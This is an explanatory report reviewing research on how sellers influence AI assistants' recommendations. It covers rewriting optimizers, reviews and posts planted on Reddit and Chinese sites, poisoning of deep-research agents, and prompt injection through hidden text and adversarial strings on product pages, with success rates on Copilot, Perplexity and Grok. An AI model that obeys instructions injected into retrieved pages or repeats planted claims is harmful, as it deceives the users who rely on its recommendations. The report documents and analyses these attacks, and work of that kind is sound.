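A method that works for one seller can stop working when others copy it. Suppose a model scores the pages of four plumbing firms, A to D, at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and lists them in that order. A rewrite adds 3 points to any page, and D, in last place, tries it first.

| Firms that have rewritten | Order in the answer | Average places gained by those firms |
|---|---|---|
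| None | A, B, C, D | – |
| D | A, B, D, C | 1 |
| C and D | A, C, B, D | 1/2 |
| B, C and D | B, A, C, D | 1/3 |
| All four | A, B, C, D | 0 |

Four firms share four places, so whenever one moves up, another moves down. D falls back to last place as soon as C rewrites its page, and A has to rewrite just to recover first place. By the end, all four have paid for rewrites and are back in their original order. Customers may still benefit if the new pages are clearer.

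When Puerto and colleagues let up to ten sellers use the same method, the average gain fell steadily with each new adopter and approached zero when everyone had adopted it. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports a worse outcome for sellers. Once 80% of competitors had rewritten their pages, pages rewritten in a single style were less visible, by Aggarwal's position-adjusted word count, than an untouched page had been when nobody was rewriting.

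Aggarwal and colleagues had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from a test in which they rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. They suggested that GEO could help small businesses compete with large ones. The two findings are compatible, because the average gain can be zero while the pages at the bottom catch up with those at the top. But a large percentage gain can be small in absolute terms, since a page that starts with 5% of the answer needs only another five percentage points to double its visibility. A page ranked fifth on Google is also doing fairly well already, and most small firms never rank that high.

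### The page still has to reach the model

*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved documents fixed. That research therefore can't show whether rewriting a page stops the assistant from retrieving it.

To test for this, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a small search engine with 171,000 web documents. A retriever matched the words of the query to those of the documents, a reranker picked the top ten results, and GPT-5 mini used them to write the answer. The researchers chose documents that had reached the model, rewrote their main text without looking at the query, put them back and searched again. On average over ten rewriting methods, the rewritten documents appeared in the first 20 retrieved results 9% less often and in the ten given to GPT-5 mini 16% less often, and the answer cited them 6% less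 often. Shopping was the only one of nine subject areas in which every method reduced citations.

The rewriting had removed words that people search for. One rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", and a retriever that matches words can't connect the two. The average loss at retrieval shrank from 9% to 2% when the researchers switched to a retriever that compares meanings. The 16% loss at reranking probably also overstates the damage, because every document in the test started in the top ten and could only stay there or drop out. A rewrite might have lifted a document that had just missed the cutoff, but the test didn't include any.

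AutoGEO fared worst. It works out general rules from what AI search engines cite and rewrites pages to match. In the full pipeline of Kim and colleagues, it cut appearances in the first 20 results by 36% and citations by 22%. Its rewrites tended to be long, which diluted the words the retriever searched for. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which introduced AutoGEO, reports that it consistently beats earlier GEO methods.

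Gains and losses at the different stages multiply. If a rewrite makes a page 40% more likely to be cited once the model has it, but 36% less likely to reach the model, the overall effect is 1.4 × 0.64 = 0.90. The page gets 10% fewer citations, although an experiment with a fixed set of documents would have shown only the 40% gain.

The table compares three studies that tested the same eight kinds of rewriting. The figures from Puerto and colleagues are for retail products and GPT-4o mini.

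| What the rewrite does | Aggarwal and colleagues: share of the answer (untouched: 19.3%) | Puerto and colleagues: places gained | Kim and colleagues: change in how often the answer cites the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds quotations | 27.2% | +0.06 | −7% |
| Adds statistics | 25.2% | −0.07 | −4% |
| Improves fluency | 24.7% | +0.06 | −1% |
| Cites sources | 24.6% | −0.01 | −4% |
| Adds technical terms | 22.7% | +0.05 | −6% |
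| Simplifies the language | 22.0% | +0.03 | −4% |
| Sounds authoritative | 21.3% | +0.11 | −3% |
| Adds unusual words | 20.5% | +0.09 | −8% |

The studies also used different models and questions, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement. But quotations, which did best by a clear margin in the first column, are unremarkable in the second column and next to last in the third.

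### Optimizers that learn from the ranking

All of these methods rewrite a page without checking how it then ranks. An automated optimizer can test a text on a model, check the resulting ranking and revise the text. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called CORE. It drafts a passage in favor of a product, adds it to the end of the product's description and asks the model to rank the product against its rivals. If the product isn't close enough to the desired place, CORE revises the passage and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

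The researchers tested CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, in 15 categories of 200 Amazon products each. Each time, the model received ten search results, with the product to be promoted listed last. Without CORE, these products never made the top five. With whichever kind of passage worked best, 80.3% came first and 91.4% reached the top five. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded most to passages written as a shopper's reasoning about which product to choose. Gemini and Grok responded most to invented recollections of a satisfied customer, and a seller who published one of these would be manipulating the assistant.

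CORE overcame the disadvantage of last place, which simple rewriting could not do. But it had a large advantage because it could refine its text against the same products it had to beat. A real seller doesn't know which ten products a customer's question will bring up.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 other methods under the same conditions in *GEO-BENCH*, which is unrelated to Aggarwal's collection of questions of the same name. They promoted 729 products and documents, one at a time, in lists of seven to ten, and shuffled each list ten times so that position couldn't decide the result. Their score is the number of places gained divided by the largest number possible, so moving from last to first scores 1.

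In the best method, one language model proposes additions and the ranking model tests them. This search scored 0.179 on Llama 3.1 8B, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and took an average of 74 trial rankings per target. A single rewrite that combined several styles scored 0.125, or about 1.1 places, without any trials. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Strings of text computed from the model's internal workings scored no more than 0.031 when the model's instructions differed from those used to design the strings. On GPT-4o mini, the hardest model to influence, no method moved a product by as much as one place on average.

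Quotations helped with all four language models in the comparison, but they lowered a product's score with a conventional reranker, which rates each item against the query separately. If such a reranker filters pages for the model, quotations that would have helped a page with the model could cause it to be dropped before the model receives it.

Nimase and colleagues also found that a result can depend heavily on the test. They took texts produced by an earlier optimizer, StealthRank, and scored them on the same model with their own procedure instead of StealthRank's. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The two procedures differed in how they worded the request, how they listed the products and whether they averaged over shuffled lists, and the researchers didn't separate the effects of these differences.

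In a November 2026 study, Kong and colleagues tested rewriting methods on live web pages with current assistants. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, all with the same specifications. One version was the original, and five rewriting methods, including CORE, produced the others. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. CORE's version came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT with GPT-6, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini 3.6.

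So newer models have not made CORE obsolete. But three of the researchers had also worked on CORE, and they let it learn from ChatGPT's rankings before the test. They also gave the assistants the addresses of the pages, so the pages did not have to compete with the rest of the web or with an established brand. The order of the addresses also mattered. At equal prices, Gemini put CORE's version first for 82.5% of the brands when the researchers shuffled the addresses, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the texts directly, put CORE's version first for under 3% of the brands and the plain original first for 45%.

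### What false claims add

CORE and most other optimizers do not separate the effect of better writing from the effect of untrue claims. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *SafeGEO*, using 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, from baby monitors to meeting-transcription software. For each request, they picked three products that suited the user less well than the best one available. They wrote a ten-line seller's page for each product in one truthful and 22 misleading versions. If a feature the user needed came only with an expensive plan, the truthful page stated this. Some misleading pages left it out or claimed the basic plan included the feature. Others were disguised as independent buyer's guides or contained instructions to the model.

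The truthful page made almost no difference. On Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, it raised the share of these products that reached the top three from 3.2% to 3.4%, while eight realistic kinds of misleading page raised it to 79.6% on average. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most resistant of the four models tested, the share was 4.6% with the truthful page and 72.6% with the misleading pages. The largest increase over the truthful page, 83.2 percentage points, came from a page that combined every trick, including instructions to the model. But pages could work without instructions, and the most effective one on Gemma was a comparison note that left out the product's flaw and referred vaguely to evidence, which put 84% of the products in the top three.

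The model's other sources still contained the correct facts. When a misleading page changed the evidence Gemma cited, Gemma overlooked the product's flaw 54% of the time, compared with 7% when the cited evidence stayed the same.

The large gains in this test came from the false or misleading content, since the truthful pages had the same layout and nearly the same length. Honest rewriting might do more for a good product with a badly written page, because all the products tested were poor choices for the user, so there was little good to say about them honestly. The pages went straight to the model, so the rates apply only once a page has been retrieved.

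### What a seller can expect

A firm like Harlow & Daughter should first find out whether assistants retrieve its page at all. If they don't, rewriting the main text is unlikely to help and may make matters worse. Changes to the title, summary and headings are more promising. When Kim and colleagues rewrote only these parts and the labels that describe a page to search engines, documents appeared in the first 20 results 22% more often. Citations rose by just 2%, because fewer documents got past the reranker. A method tailored to each stage did better, raising the share of documents cited from 50% to 58%. It put important names and numbers in the headings, opened with the main claim and stayed on one subject, all of which an honest firm can do cheaply.

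If the page does reach the model, a careful and truthful rewrite might gain the firm a place in a list of ten, but it will often gain nothing. Much of the advice vendors sell is about page features such as question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which measured live AI search engines, found that page properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. Citations mostly followed the engine's own ranking of the pages it had retrieved.

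The firm might gain much more from an optimizer like CORE, provided that it knows its competition, keeps testing as models change and is willing to invent customers. Even then, the advantage would last only until its rivals bought the same software. None of the studies that Martinez reviewed found a technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page or on what users do next. A firm whose own page never reaches the model may benefit more from appearing on sites that assistants already retrieve, and some firms arrange this by planting posts and reviews there.

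## Planting posts and reviews where assistants look

AI assistants rely heavily on a small number of websites. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026. Four draw mainly on the English-language web (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search) and six are Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). Their answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. On Wenxin, owned by the search company Baidu, 20 websites supplied 70.8% of the citations. Even on DeepSeek, which spread its citations most widely, 20 websites supplied 20.5%.

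Many of these sites carry user-generated content, such as forum comments, reviews and wiki edits. Of the ten websites that each tool cited most, an average of 8.2 let ordinary users publish something. Such sites are useful sources for assistants because they contain first-hand experience from people who usually have nothing to sell. But a business can post there too, and the assistant then presents the business's words as an ordinary user's opinion.

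To find out how easy this is, Liu's team at Fudan University in Shanghai tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 of the sites, neither opening an account nor posting was especially hard, and 18 of the 22 published posts within minutes. LinkedIn asked for an email address, and the researchers didn't reach any limit there. SMZDM, a Chinese shopping-advice site and the only one in this group that all ten tools had cited, asked for a phone number. Reddit, the site that Grok and Google's AI search cited most, was harder. Anyone with an email address can join, but many of its forums require "karma", a score that users earn when others vote for their posts, and moderators delete many posts.

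### Lists that put their publisher first

Some companies imitate independent reviews on their own websites, as Shopify and ClickUp do with lists that rank themselves first. Assistants rely heavily on the list format. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, asked ChatGPT 750 questions about the best software, products and agencies. Blog posts that listed "the best" of something made up 43.8% of the source pages. About 35% of the cited lists were on websites with few good links from other sites, and many of these did not seem to be written for human readers. In about a third of the software answers, ChatGPT cited a list published by a company that it also recommended.

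Allsopp, who works for the SEO software company Ahrefs, concluded that agencies and software companies should publish lists like these. But the data don't show that the lists cause recommendations, because a well-known company is likely to publish a list and likely to be recommended even without one.

The lists might work because an assistant checks whether a source contains a claim but not whether the source is honest, according to *AI Search Has a Spam Problem*, from the SEO agency Dejan. Dan Petrovic, who runs Dejan, estimates that Gemini works from about 2,000 words of source text per answer and that about 28% of this text comes from the top search result. A company whose list is the top result could therefore write more than a quarter of the evidence about itself. Dejan publishes its own list of the best AI SEO agencies, with itself in first place. When Petrovic began collecting examples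 of spam to train detection software, somebody submitted that list, and he accepted it as a valid example. He keeps it online because he thinks an agency that gave up the practice alone would lose visibility for its clients.

By the spring of 2026, self-promoting lists seemed to be working less well on Google. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the SEO consultant Lily Ray collected the AI Overviews for 100 searches, such as "best help desk software", on three dates between April and June. The overviews cited 323 self-promoting lists but did not recommend the publisher in 224 of those cases (69%). For help desk software, Google cited a list in which the software company Pylon ranked itself first, but instead of Pylon it recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which the list had named as competitors.

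Ray believes Google has changed how it treats these lists. That is plausible, but the figures start in April, so they can't show how often publishers were recommended before. They also don't prove the lists are useless. A little-known company might have had almost no chance of being recommended without its list, in which case even a 31% chance would be a large gain. Vendors' citation counts are mixed too. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% fall in one month, based on a sample of over two million citations. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* found that such lists still received about 11% of 232,000 citations, but only about 4% on ChatGPT.

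According to Ray, the companies Google did recommend were mostly established ones that many other websites discuss and link to. If Google now chooses this way, a company has more reason to arrange for others to praise it instead of praising itself.

### Praise from strangers

Businesses can buy this praise. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* names RedRover as one of several companies that advertise placements on Reddit as a way to change AI answers. The article also describes a thread on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, in which someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a health-tracking app. After the thread attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. A moderator came to believe the app's makers had written the post and used automated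 accounts for some of the replies. Both readers and AI assistants would have had trouble telling the thread from a real conversation.

The forum's moderators had already banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a class of compounds that companies often sell without medical approval, in late May 2026. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes their explanation that companies were using the forum to influence AI search. Their account is good evidence that companies are trying this but weak evidence that it works, because moderators can see suspicious posts without seeing what assistants do with them.

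A business can also post the same claim from several accounts or on several sites. This creates synthetic consensus, in which the sources look independent but were all placed by one interested party. The statements that Bailyn's firm places on ten or more websites have this effect if the sites appear unconnected.

Fake reviews are illegal in the United States and the European Union, but an assistant can make them harder to notice by reducing many reviews to one figure. In an experiment in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), an AI system reported that a drug had an average rating of 7.3 out of 10 from 42 reviews on Drugs.com. Ten fake perfect scores would have raised the average to 7.8, and someone who read only the AI's report would have had no reason to suspect it. Neither this experiment nor the one by Liu and colleagues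 included fake reviews, so they don't show how much such reviews change recommendations.

### Thirteen words on someone else's page

Zhang and colleagues, all at Cornell Tech in New York, tested the effect of a short promotional comment on deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. They gave three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions in 11 clusters. Each cluster covered one topic in many wordings, such as brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, or dating apps for divorced men over 50. All three agents searched Google and used GPT-4o mini to write.

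The searches repeatedly led to the same pages. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites with user-generated content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question about two vacuum cleaners. A spammer who can add text to such a page doesn't need to guess how a customer will phrase the question.

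For each agent and cluster, the researchers picked the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. They posted nothing on the real web, and instead placed software between the agent and the search engine. When a search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words praising an invented business to the end of the page's search excerpt; otherwise it changed nothing. Excerpts are about 25 words long, so roughly a third of what the agent received from the page was planted.

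With Co-STORM, the planted text reached the agent in 60.6% of runs, which is the exposure rate. Co-STORM always cited the page when this happened, but it named the invented business in only 50.6% of the exposed runs. It never named the business without exposure, so the overall mention rate is

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%.

The study's abstract gives a range of 38–51% for its main result, but this range covers only exposed runs. Across all runs, the three agents named the business 22–37% of the time.

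| Agent | What the researchers added | Exposure | Citation | Mention if exposed | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 13 words to one excerpt | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 13 words to one excerpt | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 13 words to one excerpt | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | 130 words to three full threads | 35.7% | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
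| STORM | 130 words to three full threads | 75.6% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 130 words to three full threads | 61.7% | 46.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The study's examples suggest that many mentions were favorable, though it did not count endorsements separately. Co-STORM called an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin "highly recommended" and an invented dating app the top choice for its users. It described an invented cryptocurrency more cautiously, as an emerging option alongside Bitcoin.

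How often the invented names appeared depended heavily on the topic. When Co-STORM was exposed to the text, it named the invented brunch restaurant 89% of the time, but it named the invented rival in the vacuum-cleaner comparison only 14% of the time. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in every exposed run and the invented cryptocurrency in none. These percentages often come from about ten runs, so the exact values are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models less readily accept an unknown currency than an unknown towing service. Questions about supplements for weight loss or muscle led to almost no exposure, because hardly any user-generated page came up repeatedly.

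The test with excerpts favored the spammer by assuming that a search engine would show the new comment, when it might show another part of the page. The researchers therefore also tested the agents on whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words planted at the end of each of three threads per cluster. Although the planted words were at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, agents that received them named the business nearly as often as before. Co-STORM's overall rate fell mainly because it received the planted text less often.

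After hearing that supplement forums were seeing such attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested Co-STORM on 460 more questions adapted from posts on forums such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. It reached the agent for 99 of the questions (21.5%), and 46 of the reports (10%) named the compound. That is a lower rate than for restaurants, but bad advice about an unapproved drug can do much more harm than bad advice about where to eat.

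In a headline, 404 Media called this kind of manipulation trivially easy. The study supports that for the last step, in which a model that has received a planted sentence passes it on. It did not test whether moderators would delete the comment first. The researchers also chose each page after watching the agent search for the same questions, which outsiders can't do with a commercial product. On the other hand, they put the text at the end of the page, where it is least likely to be noticed, whereas a spammer could use fake votes to move a comment to the top.

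The researchers also didn't attack any commercial agents, since that would have meant posting false material on the real web. They only recorded which sources two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-generated sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which cited one YouTube video about canceling Comcast's internet service in 19 reports. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, they accounted for 3 of 748 citations. It may have retrieved more of these sites without citing them, but this evidence suggests that a Reddit comment would rarely get into its reports. The results from three open-source agents using an old model therefore may not hold for ChatGPT.

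### An invented protocol on ten live assistants

Liu and colleagues published false material on the real web, but only on subjects where they expected it to do no harm, and they later deleted what they could. In April 2026 they wrote 27 articles, covering three topics on nine sites. The topics were an invented ergonomic keyboard, an invented engineering method for spacecraft fuel tanks called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognize them in an assistant's answer.

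Over the next seven days, the researchers collected 1,004 answers from the ten AI search tools. Of these, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The fuel-tank protocol did best by far, and eight of the ten tools cited it within the week. Once a tool had begun to cite the protocol, 62.9% of its answers on the subject did so and 32.2% repeated a planted detail. These higher rates exclude answers given before a tool's first citation and all answers from the two tools that never cited the protocol.

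The choice of website mattered more than the number of articles. For five obscure travel destinations, the researchers published one article on a site that the tools often cited and a matching article on a site they seldom or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. The researchers kept adding articles to the other sites, and the most successful of these sites needed 20 before it appeared in answers. Forty articles on a self-hosted website received no citations within a week. A week may be too short to judge a new site, since Burke's invented deodorant brand was first cited after about three weeks. Still, the delay explains why a firm in a hurry would post on someone else's site.

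Publishing more articles on a site that the tools already cited seemed to increase citations. The ten tools produced 24 citations with one article on the Chinese media site Sohu, and 128 with 20 articles. The increase is uncertain because the test used a different invented topic for each number of articles.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten more invented businesses and products, including a snack shop, a bookstore, a toy and a smart door latch. They published one article about each on Sohu, on YouTube and on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the articles and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one tool's answers. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the tools apparently misread. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited articles about the most inventions, while DeepSeek cited none.

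### Why the press reported a weaker result

Southern (2026) reported in the Search Engine Journal article *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four English-web tools had cited the invented concept but mostly hadn't cited other topics. A count of the tools that cited each topic shows that this is correct for the first three.

| Topic | English-web tools (of 4) | Chinese tools (of 6) |
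|---|---|---|
| Invented fuel-tank protocol | 4 | 4 |
| Future of junior programmers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented keyboard | 0 | 3 |

The ten later inventions did better. Liu and colleagues don't give a full breakdown by tool, but their totals imply a minimum for the English-web tools. DeepSeek cited nothing, so at most five Chinese tools could have cited any invention. Eight tools cited an invented photography project, so at least three of them were English-web tools. By the same reasoning, at least two English-web tools cited the snack shop, and at least one cited each of two other inventions. So planted articles reached English-web tools on several subjects, although the evidence for the Chinese tools is stronger.

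Part of the difference may come from where the researchers published. Seven of the nine sites in the first experiment were Chinese, and English-web tools rarely cite most Chinese sites. The nine did not include Reddit, which two of those tools cited more than any other site. Competition from other pages may explain the weak result for the question about programmers, since people had already discussed that question at length. It can't easily explain the keyboard result, because nobody else had written about a product with that name.

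Like Germain's hot dog ranking, the successful inventions had hardly any competition when someone asked about them by name. When a customer asks instead for a good snack shop nearby, every real shop is a possible answer, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that their method can reliably change rankings or recommendations.

Zhang and colleagues asked questions that customers ask, such as which antivirus program is best, but they simulated the posts and used open-source agents. Liu and colleagues used real posts and live assistants, but mostly tested names that had no competition. Neither study shows that a planted post can move a product above established brands in a commercial assistant's recommendations and keep it there, or that it brings in sales.

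### Fourteen dollars

Liu and colleagues also hired a Chinese GEO vendor, posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication on PedoSAT, an imaging technique they had invented. The vendor offered to rewrite their material and post it where AI tools would find it, at prices up to $140 a year. The researchers paid $14 for the cheapest option, which targets a single AI tool.

The payment to the vendor cleared at 6:16 in the evening. By 6:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. At 7:44 Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, answered a question about PedoSAT by citing one of the posts on Sohu and repeated invented details from it. None of the tools had given those details before the purchase.

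This was one purchase, with one confirmed success, for a name that nobody else was using, so it is weak evidence of what a plumber would get for the same money. But it shows how a vendor can get around the barriers that a newcomer faces. Four of the 13 posts were on Toutiao, a news site that the researchers had found hard to use because it requires accounts to have at least 1,000 followers. The vendor already had accounts there. Those accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, which suggests that the vendor uses them for many clients.

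### How long planted posts last

AI assistants can keep citing a planted post after it has been deleted. Liu and colleagues took down their first 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations became less frequent, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the fuel-tank protocol on each of the four days, most likely because it was using stored copies. A false post may therefore disappear from a forum while people who ask an assistant still receive its claims.

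A site can still remove an entire campaign if it finds one. OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking AI visibility, created four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and filled them with artificial activity. According to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), the communities had 240 posts and 474 AI citations when Reddit removed all four for content manipulation. Reddit had an easier job than usual because OtterlyAI had published a study describing its method, which a vendor that spreads a few sentences over old accounts does not do.

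Reddit says it has been detecting manipulation for 20 years. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's new AI tools remove nearly two million fake votes a day and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. But Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can hardly ban people from recommending a restaurant, and a planted recommendation may look the same as a sincere one.

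The moderators of r/biohackers responded by banning the subject. One of them, quoted in TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, said the team was particularly worried about how to prevent "actual physical harm". The ban makes the forum less useful to companies selling peptides, but it also stops people who have taken the drugs from starting a thread to warn others.

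## Instructions slipped to the assistant, on pages and in its memory

Some sellers tell an assistant directly what to answer, rather than giving it a false reason to recommend them, as a planted review does. Suppose Harlow & Daughter adds a line to its web page, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend no other plumber in Easterby. Customers can't see the line, but an assistant that retrieves the page receives it and may follow it. This is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside material as an instruction instead of as content to read.

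### Why a model can take a page for an order

Most software keeps commands apart from data, so a word processor doesn't carry out the sentences in a letter. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one long sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the marks are part of the same sequence, and the model heeds them only because it learned to in training. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the model's structure separates instructions from data, so a sentence on a web page can work as a command if it resembles one.

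Training models to be helpful by following instructions may make this worse. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model trained this way can respond to anything that looks like a user's request, wherever it appears.

### Ten coffee machines

In 2024 several research groups measured what sellers could gain from this weakness, using models that are now long out of date. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama-2, a model whose weights Meta had published, descriptions of ten invented coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They then had a program search for a string of text *s* that would make the model put a chosen machine first when its description contained *s*. The program tried to minimize

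*L*(*s*) = −log *P*(answer starts with the chosen machine | request, ten descriptions, *s*),

which falls as the desired answer becomes more likely. The string started as a row of asterisks. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program replaced one token (a word or part of a word) with another that looked likely to lower *L*, judging by a calculation on the model's weights. The finished string is mostly gibberish. Nobody would recognize it as an order, but it has the same effect as one.

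One of the machines cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it to someone who wanted an affordable one. After 100 rounds of the program's search, it came first. But when the researchers shuffled the ten descriptions, the string improved the machine's place in only about 40% of 200 trials and made no difference in nearly all the others. The string for an $89 machine that usually came second lowered its place about as often as it raised it. Strings worked better on shuffled lists if the program had also shuffled the list during its search.

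A seller couldn't have computed such a string for ChatGPT, because its weights are secret, and Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test a live system. Nimase and colleagues found that such strings also have little effect once the model's instructions change.

### Orders in plain language

Pfrommer and colleagues collected manufacturers' web pages for real products, with eight brands in each of 50 categories, and asked language models to recommend one. In each category, they chose the product the model ranked lowest on average. A second language model wrote text to add to the top of that product's page, tested it and revised the most promising attempts.

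| Model | Average places gained in a list of eight | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

Injected text on a product's page moved the product up five places in GPT-4 Turbo's ranking, which is surprising because the page's ordinary text had hardly any influence on that ranking. The ranking mostly followed the product's brand and model name. A model may therefore follow sellers' injected instructions even when their ordinary claims have little effect on it. GPT-4 Turbo was also easier to manipulate than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

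Sonar was a Perplexity model that could read the live web. The researchers put altered pages on a server, each containing 15 copies of the text that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo. The result shows that an injection can work on a system it wasn't designed for. The researchers gave Sonar the pages' addresses, so the test didn't show whether the pages would have turned up in a search.

### Cameras that don't exist

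In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested assistants in public use in early 2024. They set up 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website and hid instructions in some of them. They asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when its page had no instruction and 59.4% of the time when it had one. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

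Even 34.0% is high for a camera that doesn't exist, but the researchers had named the cameras in their question and told Copilot where to find them. The published table lists 57.9% for the real cameras both before and after the attack. An earlier version by Nestaas and colleagues gives that figure only once, so it probably comes from a single measurement and can't show how much the established brands lost. A rival did lose in a test with only invented cameras. Copilot recommended two comparable cameras every time until one camera's page carried an instruction. It then recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

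To test whether the attack worked without such help, the researchers put an instruction in a footnote on their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The footnote claimed the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked assistants about the laboratory without mentioning GitHub. Copilot and three models on Perplexity read the page in 28 runs and repeated the claim in all of them.

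The GitHub page was among the top five results for the laboratory's web address, a rank that few camera sellers reach when someone searches for the best camera. But a page can rank much lower and still affect the answer. In one set of searches on popular topics, Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth on Bing half the time.

An instruction on one page can also promote something on another. Nestaas and colleagues hid an instruction in an unrelated news page, telling Copilot to cite only one invented newspaper. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% when a page promoted its own product. But in 80% of the successful cases, Copilot's answer didn't mention the page that contained the instruction. A seller who used this method could plausibly deny involvement.

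### When everyone gives orders

When every seller rewrites its page, the gains tend to cancel out. If they all inject instructions instead, they can all end up worse off, because an assistant doesn't have to recommend a fixed number of businesses and may recommend none. The table gives invented chances that an assistant recommends each of two plumbers, with Harlow & Daughter's chance listed first and its rival's second.

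| | Rival adds no instruction | Rival adds an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow & Daughter adds no instruction | 80%, 80% | 20%, 90% |
| Harlow & Daughter adds an instruction | 90%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

Harlow & Daughter does better by adding an instruction whatever the rival does. It gets 90% instead of 80% if the rival doesn't add one, and 40% instead of 20% if the rival does. The same is true of the rival. If both follow this reasoning, each gets 40%, half of what they would have had if neither had cheated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

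Nestaas and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four products and varied how many of their pages contained instructions. A seller could gain by adding instructions, however many of the others already had. But when all four pages contained them, the products received fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models available on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several conflicting instructions.

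The dilemma depends on how the model reacts. In another test, Claude 3 Opus chose among several tools for fetching news. It normally picked a neutral one that drew on many outlets. A single rival could get chosen instead by making wild accusations against the other tools, but when several rivals tried this, Claude went back to the neutral tool or used none. If assistants reliably dropped any page containing instructions for them, sellers would have no reason to write such pages.

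### Hidden text today

The success rates from 2024 are weak evidence of how well these attacks work on current assistants. Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft changed Bing in response. Microsoft says Copilot now blocks known injection patterns and distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content.

Hidden instructions still work on some current systems. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI got Grok to obey instructions hidden in a web page in about 40% of roughly 20 attempts, though the aim was to steal data rather than promote a product.

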